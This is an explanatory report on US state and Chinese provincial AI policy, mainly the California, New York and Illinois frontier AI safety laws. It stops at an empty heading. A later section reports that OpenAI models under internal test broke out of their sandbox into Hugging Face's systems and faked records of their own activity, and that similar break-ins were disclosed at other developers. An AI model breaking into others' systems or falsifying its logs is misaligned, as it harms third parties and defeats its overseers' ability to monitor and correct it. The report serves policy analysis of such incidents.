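# State and provincial AI policy in the United States and China: does it slow or speed up AI?

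## What power do US states and Chinese provinces have over AI?

Subnational governments make much of the AI policy in both the United States and China. In the United States, these are the states, counties and cities. In China, they are the provinces, cities and four large municipalities with the rank of provinces, including Beijing and Shanghai. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and the federal government has tried to override state laws of this kind. Shanghai and Shenzhen, by contrast, have regulations meant mainly to promote the AI industry.

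How much a state or province can slow or speed up AI depends on what the national constitution lets it do and on who can overrule it or replace its leaders. National law prevails over local law in both countries. The countries differ much more in who picks local leaders and in what a national leader can do about a state or province that defies national policy.

### US states

A US state can pass a law on AI without the federal government's permission. The federal government has only the powers that the US Constitution grants it. The states have a general power to govern, which lawyers call the "police power", and they use it to legislate for public health, safety and welfare. By default, this power lets them regulate AI developers. A state's voters elect its legislators and governor, and the president cannot dismiss any of these officials.

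Courts will strike down a state law that breaches the Constitution, for example by restricting free speech. They will also set aside a state law that federal law overrides, which is called preemption. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it whatever their own state's laws provide. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) quote a scholar who thinks preemption is probably the constitutional doctrine that courts use most often. It comes in three forms: express, field and conflict.

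Preemption is express when Congress or a federal agency writes it into a statute or regulation. For example, the 1978 statute that deregulated air travel bars states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services". Litigation then focuses on the wording, because a clause that preempts state laws "related to" a subject displaces more of them than a clause that preempts only laws "covering" it.

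Field preemption does not require such a clause. Courts sometimes infer that states have no room to regulate a subject, even with rules that would only supplement the federal ones, because Congress has regulated it so thoroughly or the national interest in it is so dominant. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety, the registration of foreigners and railway locomotive equipment.

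Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both a state law and a particular federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Judges disagree about how readily to find such an obstacle, because they must first decide what Congress's purpose was. In a 2009 case, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Supreme Court routinely struck down state laws based on purposes not found in the text of any statute.

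Courts have often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it made that clear. But they apply this presumption unevenly, so a state defending an AI law cannot count on it. In 2016 the Supreme Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a federal law has a clause expressly overriding state law, and lower courts have disagreed about this since.

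All three forms of preemption require a valid federal statute or a regulation that an agency has authority to issue. A president's opposition to a state law is not enough. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) concludes from Supreme Court case law that Congress also cannot simply forbid states to legislate on a subject. Congress must create a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved, which here would be AI companies. How substantial that scheme must be is debatable. The 1978 airline statute displaced state rules even though it mostly removed federal ones.

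Preemption also varies in how much power it leaves the states. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, as many are when they set a minimum wage above the federal one. A federal ceiling bars states from being stricter. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state rules and set a far weaker national standard. Congress can also make exceptions. When it overrode state limits on car exhaust in 1967, it let California, which had acted first, apply for a waiver.

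Whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling for AI rules probably matters more than whether it legislates at all. A floor could only add to what the states require of developers, while a ceiling set below California's law would leave developers with fewer duties than if Congress had done nothing.

### Chinese provinces and cities

China is a unitary state, so its provinces have only the powers that the central government gives them. The official English text of the constitution leaves room for local initiative, but "under unified central leadership". All local governments are subordinate to the State Council, the national cabinet, which can change or revoke their decisions.

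Even so, provinces and cities legislate a great deal. Their legislatures, called people's congresses, pass binding rules known as local regulations. China Daily's *More than 5,000 new regulations enacted at local level in 10 years* (2025) counts 323 cities with this power, not including the municipalities that rank as provinces.

Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a province may pass regulations to suit its own conditions as long as they do not contravene the constitution, national laws or the State Council's administrative regulations. Only the national legislature may make law on certain subjects, including crimes and punishments and the basic systems of taxation, civil law and foreign trade. On most other subjects, a province may legislate before a national rule exists, which is useful with a technology as new as AI. Once a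 national law takes effect, any local provision that contradicts it is void, and the local legislature must revise or repeal it.

Ordinary cities have less power to legislate. The province must approve their regulations, which can cover only matters such as urban and rural development and management, ecological conservation, historic preservation and community-level governance. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the law's latest amendments, "management" has come to include services for, and administration of, individuals and organisations in general. That definition might well be broad enough to let a city legislate on AI.

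The centre enforces this hierarchy through a filing system called "recording and review". Localities must file each new regulation within 30 days of promulgating it. Staff of the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that legislates between the NPC's annual sessions, then check it against national law. If they object, the local legislature has two months to reply. If it refuses to change the regulation, the Standing Committee can annul it. One review in 2020, after China adopted its Civil Code, found 2,850 official documents that needed amendment or repeal, according to NPC Observer. The system differs from US preemption partly because a province must defend its regulation to the legislature that wrote the national law, while a US state can go before an independent court.

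Special economic zones have wider powers. China began setting up these areas, of which Shenzhen is the best known, around 1980 to try out market reforms. With the NPC's authorization, the province or city that contains a zone may pass regulations that modify national laws, and the modified rules prevail inside the zone. A Shenzhen regulation on skilled workers, listed by Shenzhen Government Online, is based on the "basic principles" of national law and the zone's own circumstances. This standard is easier to meet than not contradicting national law at all. Shanghai has a separate authorization for its Pudong New Area, and the island province of Hainan has special lawmaking powers for its free trade port.

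When a zone files a regulation, it has to explain each departure from national law. The authority that gave the zone its power to make regulations can annul one that exceeds that power, and can also revoke the power.

China is a party-state, in which one party directs the government at every level and appoints its leaders, so formal law only partly explains how a province is governed. By law, a provincial people's congress elects the governor and can remove them. In practice, the Communist Party's Organization Department assigns people to posts across the whole system, and Party rank takes precedence over government rank (Congressional Research Service, *China Primer*, 2025). The most senior official in a province is the secretary of its Party committee. The governor serves as one of the secretary's deputies (Lawrence, *China's Political System in Charts*, 2021). In a city, the Party secretary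 likewise outranks the mayor.

The Communist Party chooses China's provincial leaders, whereas the US federal government cannot appoint a state's governor. Caixin's *China Names Top Market Regulator Luo Wen as Hebei Party Chief* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Luo, the head of the national market regulator, became Party secretary of Hebei, the province that surrounds Beijing, and that the previous secretary was due for another posting. In an appointment closer to the AI industry, Shenzhen's top official became governor of the surrounding province, according to Caixin's *Shenzhen Party Chief Meng Fanli Named Governor of Guangdong* (2025). Wang Weizhong, Meng's predecessor in Shenzhen, had previously held the governorship. Chinese local leaders owe both their current job and their next one to the Party, which is a reason to expect few of them to refuse its orders openly.

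### Brakes, accelerators and checks

A brake is a rule or decision that stops, delays or sets conditions on building or deploying AI. An accelerator is a rule, subsidy or exemption meant to speed up either one. A check is a power to brake that its holder can use even when the central government objects, and many brakes do not meet that test.

Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) describes government guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use Chinese-made AI chips. One project in a northwestern province, which had planned to use chips from the American company Nvidia, was halted before construction started. The sources did not identify the regulators behind the order, and it was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide, so the province's role is not publicly known. If provincial officials halted the project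 on Beijing's orders, they slowed AI development, but only by carrying out central policy. A province that can stop a data centre only when Beijing wants it stopped has no check on central power. A case where Beijing wanted a data centre and the province did not would show whether the province has such a check.

The guidance is also hard to classify as slowing or speeding up AI. It held up a project, but it would also bring business to domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and that could speed up Chinese AI later. Reuters noted that in the meantime it risked widening China's gap with the United States in computing power.

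A state law that binds AI developers against the president's wishes is a check on the president's power. Congress can remove that check by passing a statute that bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones, but until it does, the state need not back down. Even a legally secure state law will not slow anyone down if it requires only what companies already do.

### Where the developers are

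These powers matter more for governments that have leading AI developers in their territory. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California: OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View, and Meta in Menlo Park. China's leading developers are spread across four cities: ByteDance and Moonshot in Beijing, MiniMax in Shanghai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and Tencent and Huawei in Shenzhen.

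A government has direct power over AI developers on its territory. It can inspect their offices, protect employees who report dangers, and tax or subsidise the business. Companies often threaten to leave when they lobby, but moving is hard when their researchers and investors all live nearby.

US states also have power over AI companies based elsewhere, because they control market access and can set conditions on what businesses offer to their residents. New York's AI bill, as Fu and Phillips-Robins described it in September 2025, would have barred developers from releasing in the state any model that posed "unreasonable" risks. A Californian developer could have avoided that rule only by giving up its New York customers. A company might do without a small state's customers for a while, but doing without New York's or California's would be harder.

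California has used its market this way before. In the early 1960s it issued the country's first limits on car emissions. The car industry fought them, then accepted two standards, one for California and one for the rest of the country. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, the industry asked Congress for national ones because it didn't want more than two standards.

The pressure towards a single standard may be stronger with AI. Training a model costs a great deal, serving one more customer costs little, and developers sell much the same model everywhere. Following the strictest large state's rules nationwide may be cheaper than maintaining separate versions. That would give California influence well beyond its borders, which is one of the better arguments for preemption, since voters in Texas have no say in California's laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins saw no state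 about to set national AI policy this way, though they wrote before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws.

In China, much depends on political rank. The leaders of six places, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, have consistently held seats since 2007 in the Politburo, a group of about two dozen people near the top of the Party, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. A seat brings a local leader closer to national decisions before they are final, but gives no right to defy them afterwards. Legal powers also vary. Shanghai can legislate both as a province and under its Pudong authorization, and Shenzhen can use its zone powers. Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, has none of these powers, and its regulations need Zhejiang province's approval before they take effect.

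## What do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois each require the biggest AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The three laws are close copies of one another. None lets a state official block a training run or a model release, although two earlier bills would have let a court do so.

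Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first of the three laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. The amended version became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Some of the Act's duties begin in January 2027 and the rest a year later.

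### Who has to comply

The main definitions come from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), and New York and Illinois adopted them almost word for word. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need over three years to do that many. The count includes later training the developer does on an existing model.

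A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties fall on this group. Revenue is an odd proxy for danger, because a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had nothing yet to sell would have only light duties, however powerful its model. All three statutes reserve their main penalties for large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignored its duties would face no fine under them.

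The computing threshold may soon be outdated. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis of SB 53 that, as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less computing power to train. California's technology department must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

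The laws are mostly about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
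- evaded the control of its developer or user

Biased decisions, lost jobs and everyday fraud are outside these laws altogether.

### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. It must also cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that anyone could use to run a copy of the model, and how it deals with the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight.

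The developer largely decides what its framework commits it to. The Assembly committee acknowledged that SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with these risks. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test.

Once a developer has a framework, though, it must follow it. If the framework rules out releasing any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, releasing one would break the law. The developer can, however, change the framework first. It must publish any material change within 30 days and give a justification, but the statutes set no standard for the justification.

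Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a separate transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of its release. The basic report includes the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The leading developers already publish "system cards", reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and all three states accept a system card that contains the required information. The report need not delay a release, because it is due on release day and nobody has to approve it.

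Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Reports to the state

Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents". California gives them 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they learn enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If lives are in imminent danger, all three states require developers to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

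The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only event that counts without causing harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A model breaking into another company's systems during a test, as several did in 2026, would probably not count unless one of these conditions also applied.

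Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must do this every three months or on another agreed schedule, though in California the developer can specify a different reasonable schedule itself. This is one of the more useful duties, because a developer may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. But the reporting duty itself does not require an assessment, though the developer's framework must explain how it assesses internal risks. The public cannot obtain these summaries, or the incident reports, through freedom of information requests.

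New York and Illinois added a registration requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company's owners, offices and contacts. The developer also pays a share of the programme's running costs. The statement must be renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

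A state can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give whoever made a report monthly updates. Employees without these safety duties would have to rely on older whistleblower laws. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

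Under California's SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a judge for an immediate order against the employer. The law provides for no other court order, including one to protect the public from a model.

Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish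 a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. The act does not assign anyone to judge whether the model is safe. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily. Still, an outside auditor with access to internal records can catch a company whose practices contradict its public statements, which state officials would struggle to do from published documents.

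Finding auditors may be hard. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence from the developers.

### Penalties and enforcement

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
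| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
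| Internal-use summaries go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
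| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Bars local rules | Yes | No | Yes |

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Developers may well care more about bad publicity, or the threat of it, than about the fines.

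California and Illinois also stop their own cities from regulating in this area, as Congress could do to the states. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not impose its own such rules on OpenAI or Anthropic. The version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed goes further, making the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". Under that version, even Chicago and other cities that normally have broad powers to govern themselves could not regulate these models.

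### What lawmakers took out

California came close to enacting a much tougher law in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to have strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to promptly shut down both the training run and every copy of the model under their control. These rules would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as some models made by further training an existing one.

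SB 1047 would also have banned companies from releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm". That meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, a court order to stop. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and then $300 million, compared with SB 53's flat $1 million.

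The developer would have made the first judgement about risk, and the state would have had to sue if it disagreed. This was therefore not a licensing system, but a judge could still have kept a model off the market.

Newsom vetoed the bill. In the veto message, which the Assembly committee reprinted, Newsom argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. The first objection applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, since it has the same computing threshold and also takes revenue into account. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill mainly in how much it requires.

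Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. The state Senate passed an early version 37–0, and lawmakers then narrowed it further. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a clause requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final law does not contain it.

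Anthropic supported SB 53, as did labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Some of these positions may predate the last changes to the bill, which came days before the committee's hearing in September 2025.

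New York narrowed its bill in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It did not regulate the start of training, but it let the attorney general seek an injunction, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to report thefts of model weights and failures of safety controls that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

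The AI Alliance, an industry group, opposed that version. It argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products and that the bill would hold back open-source AI, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. It also expected developers to keep advanced models out of New York. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the New York bill was better than California's law because the bill banned unreasonably dangerous releases and so gave the state a way to act against a careless company.

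A month later, Hochul's agreement with legislators removed the release ban and the injunctions, cut the penalties to their present level, and replaced most of the text with language from California's law. It also added some provisions, including the reports on internal use and a dedicated office that can write rules and add reporting requirements.

The Illinois bill built on the weaker California and New York laws and added audits, which California had twice failed to enact. It had sponsors from both parties, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) described it neutrally. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. They had reason to accept it, since California already required most of the same things from them and the audits, the costly new part, were more than a year away. Latham & Watkins expects companies that comply in California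 and New York to need only modest adjustments before the audits begin.

### Can any of these laws stop a model?

A developer in California, New York or Illinois does not need the state's permission to train or release a model, and none of the three statutes lets an official or judge forbid either one because the model is dangerous. New York's amended act provides only for civil penalties, although Gluck lists injunctions among its remedies.

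Registration is the requirement closest to a licence, since New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without it. But developers provide names and addresses on the form, and neither act provides for refusing a registration because a model is unsafe. A company that did not register would owe the daily fine.

An attorney general could also try to use older laws, which all three statutes leave in place. For example, California's Unfair Competition Law allows court orders against unlawful business practices, and a judge might use it to make a developer publish a missing report. Blocking a release would be harder, because releasing a dangerous model does not in itself violate SB 53, though it does if the developer's own framework rules it out. The strongest restraint in these laws is therefore the developer's own framework, which the developer can change.

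### A worked example

A hypothetical San Francisco company had $600 million in revenue in 2026. On 1 February 2027, it starts training its first frontier model, which will use 2 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model to customers nationwide on 1 June. The company exceeds both the revenue and compute thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer in all three states.

- **1 February 2027.** California's duties begin. The company needs a published framework, an anonymous reporting channel and notices telling safety staff about their rights. It starts sending California quarterly summaries of any assessments of internal-use risk.
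- **By 1 June 2027.** Before operating in New York and Illinois, the company registers with both states and pays its share of their costs. New York's framework duty now applies too, and the California document should largely satisfy it. On release day the company publishes a transparency report for all three states, with its risk summaries in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires. Its quarterly summaries now go to three agencies.
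- **1 September 2027.** Staff discover a critical safety incident. Reports to New York and Illinois are due on 4 September, and the report to California by 16 September. If lives are in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to alert an authority.
- **1 January 2028.** If the company's revenue in 2027 was still above $500 million, Illinois's framework and audit duties begin, and it must hire its first auditor that year.

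The company never has to wait for an official's answer. If it hid the September incident from all three states, first-violation penalties would total at most $3 million, or 0.5% of its 2026 revenue. If its revenue were $400 million instead, the laws would still require the incident reports and a basic transparency report, but not the framework, the registrations or the audit.

### Would a Chinese developer be covered?

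Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. As written, the laws can apply to them. California's definitions set no limit based on nationality or location, and they define "deploy" to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which would cover posting its weights online. New York's act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, but a Chinese model running on a computer in Manhattan would seem to meet that condition. Latham & Watkins reads the Illinois act as having a similar limit.

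The laws' size thresholds are a bigger obstacle to covering Chinese developers. The Assembly committee named R1, a 2025 model from DeepSeek, as an example of a modern frontier model, but R1 almost certainly fell below the computing threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models are larger, and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power went into them. Alibaba and Tencent take in tens of billions of dollars a year, well above the $500 million revenue threshold. A younger company might fall below it and so avoid the penalties, even if its model crossed the computing threshold.

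New York's original bill would have covered more models. It counted a model as a frontier model if the developer had trained it on the output of a larger frontier model (distillation) and had spent more than $5 million on computing power for this. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025 of distilling its models. But the bill would still have applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the clause might not have covered DeepSeek either. The final act leaves the clause out.

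To enforce these laws against a company, a state court needs some connection between the company and the state, and posting files on a public website may not be enough. Collecting a fine would be easier from Alibaba, which runs a cloud business in the United States, than from a start-up whose staff and servers are all in China. An American company that only hosts a downloaded Chinese model has none of these duties, because it did not train the model. If it trains the model further, it might become a frontier developer itself, because the computing count includes the original training run. SB 1047 set a specific threshold for that situation, but the three enacted laws leave it unclear.

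## Have the state laws slowed or changed frontier AI development?

The state laws do not appear to have delayed any frontier model so far. Only California's SB 53 was in force during 2026. It led to no publicly known fines or lawsuits in its first eleven months, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of developers' compliance costs. Its biggest test came in July, when OpenAI's models attacked another company. State officials decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

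### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

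Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm. These are tampering with or theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a catastrophic risk that comes about. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it fit none of them, not even loss of control, which is probably how most people would describe what happened. OpenAI therefore had to report the attack only if it met every condition of the fourth kind, which covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found each of these conditions uncertain.

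In July it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had just used every means available to finish their task. In late August, after Snow had testified, the research non-profit METR reported that the models had faked some records of their own activity, which strengthened the evidence for deception.

The exception for evaluations is also open to argument. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treated it as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. The test measured hacking ability, and as far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed it to make models deceive their developer. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exception applies only to evaluations meant to elicit such deception.

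The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the kinds of conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so a small one could plausibly count as a warning of something worse. Snow's conclusion was defensible, but it was not the only one the statute allowed.

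Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the law calls for a judgment about whether a model deceived its developer, or has become more dangerous, before officials have the details they need to make it. The report is supposed to provide those details.

The state might not have learned much even from a mandatory report. Developers need to supply little more than the date and a short summary, and the state keeps these reports confidential. The public learned more from OpenAI's announcement and from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI allowed to investigate. But OpenAI limited what they could look at. They examined the 18 days ending on 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

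Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon afterwards, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those either. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws would not have covered the break-ins even if they had been in force. New York has one advantage in that its new AI office can add reporting requirements without a new statute.

Earlier bills might have covered the incident. New York's original bill covered some failures of safety controls even when nobody was hurt. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. In July, he had defended SB 53 to KQED as "meaningful and impactful".

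### California's response

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, questioned compliance with the law as well as its reporting threshold. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said, seven months after the law took effect.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. It also wanted developers to have to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

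Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, a company that specialises in controlling AI systems, argued that the extra staff and technology would create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made much the same point to Newsom a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state rules. It wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

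The suspicion may be fair about OpenAI's motives, but it is a weaker guide to the likely effect. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. With the same threshold, a monitoring duty would fall on Google, Meta, Anthropic and a few others that can afford it. It would shield OpenAI from start-ups only if lawmakers extended it to smaller companies. Kimura also accepted that more capable models might need such protections.

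Under OpenAI's wider strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", states would adopt compatible rules while Congress argues, and those rules would later become the national standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed the specific request but said the strategy "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request, with the reporting threshold still in place. On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the governor wanted advice on requiring outside safety evaluators, independent checks of developers' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Newsom also asked how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents".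 SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, would have required both a kill switch and outside audits. The order applied only to the agencies, so it did not change developers' duties under SB 53.

That autumn, Newsom also signed SB 813, which lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A California Senate press release calls SB 813 the first such law in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state with one, after Connecticut and Virginia. The SB 813 framework is voluntary for developers, but it may prove useful later if it helps produce the qualified auditors that a mandatory scheme would need.

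Other bills that Newsom signed in September regulate particular uses of AI. SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. These laws may affect what companies sell, but they do not restrict how anyone trains a frontier model.

The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a developer to shut down a model immediately in an emergency. It could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without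 human input. However, AI Special Session, a campaign which wants the cap to start now, quotes the agencies' report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

A shutdown power would restrain AI more strongly than SB 1047, under which the attorney general would have had to ask a court. But the legislature has to enact it first, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

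### Complaints and investigations

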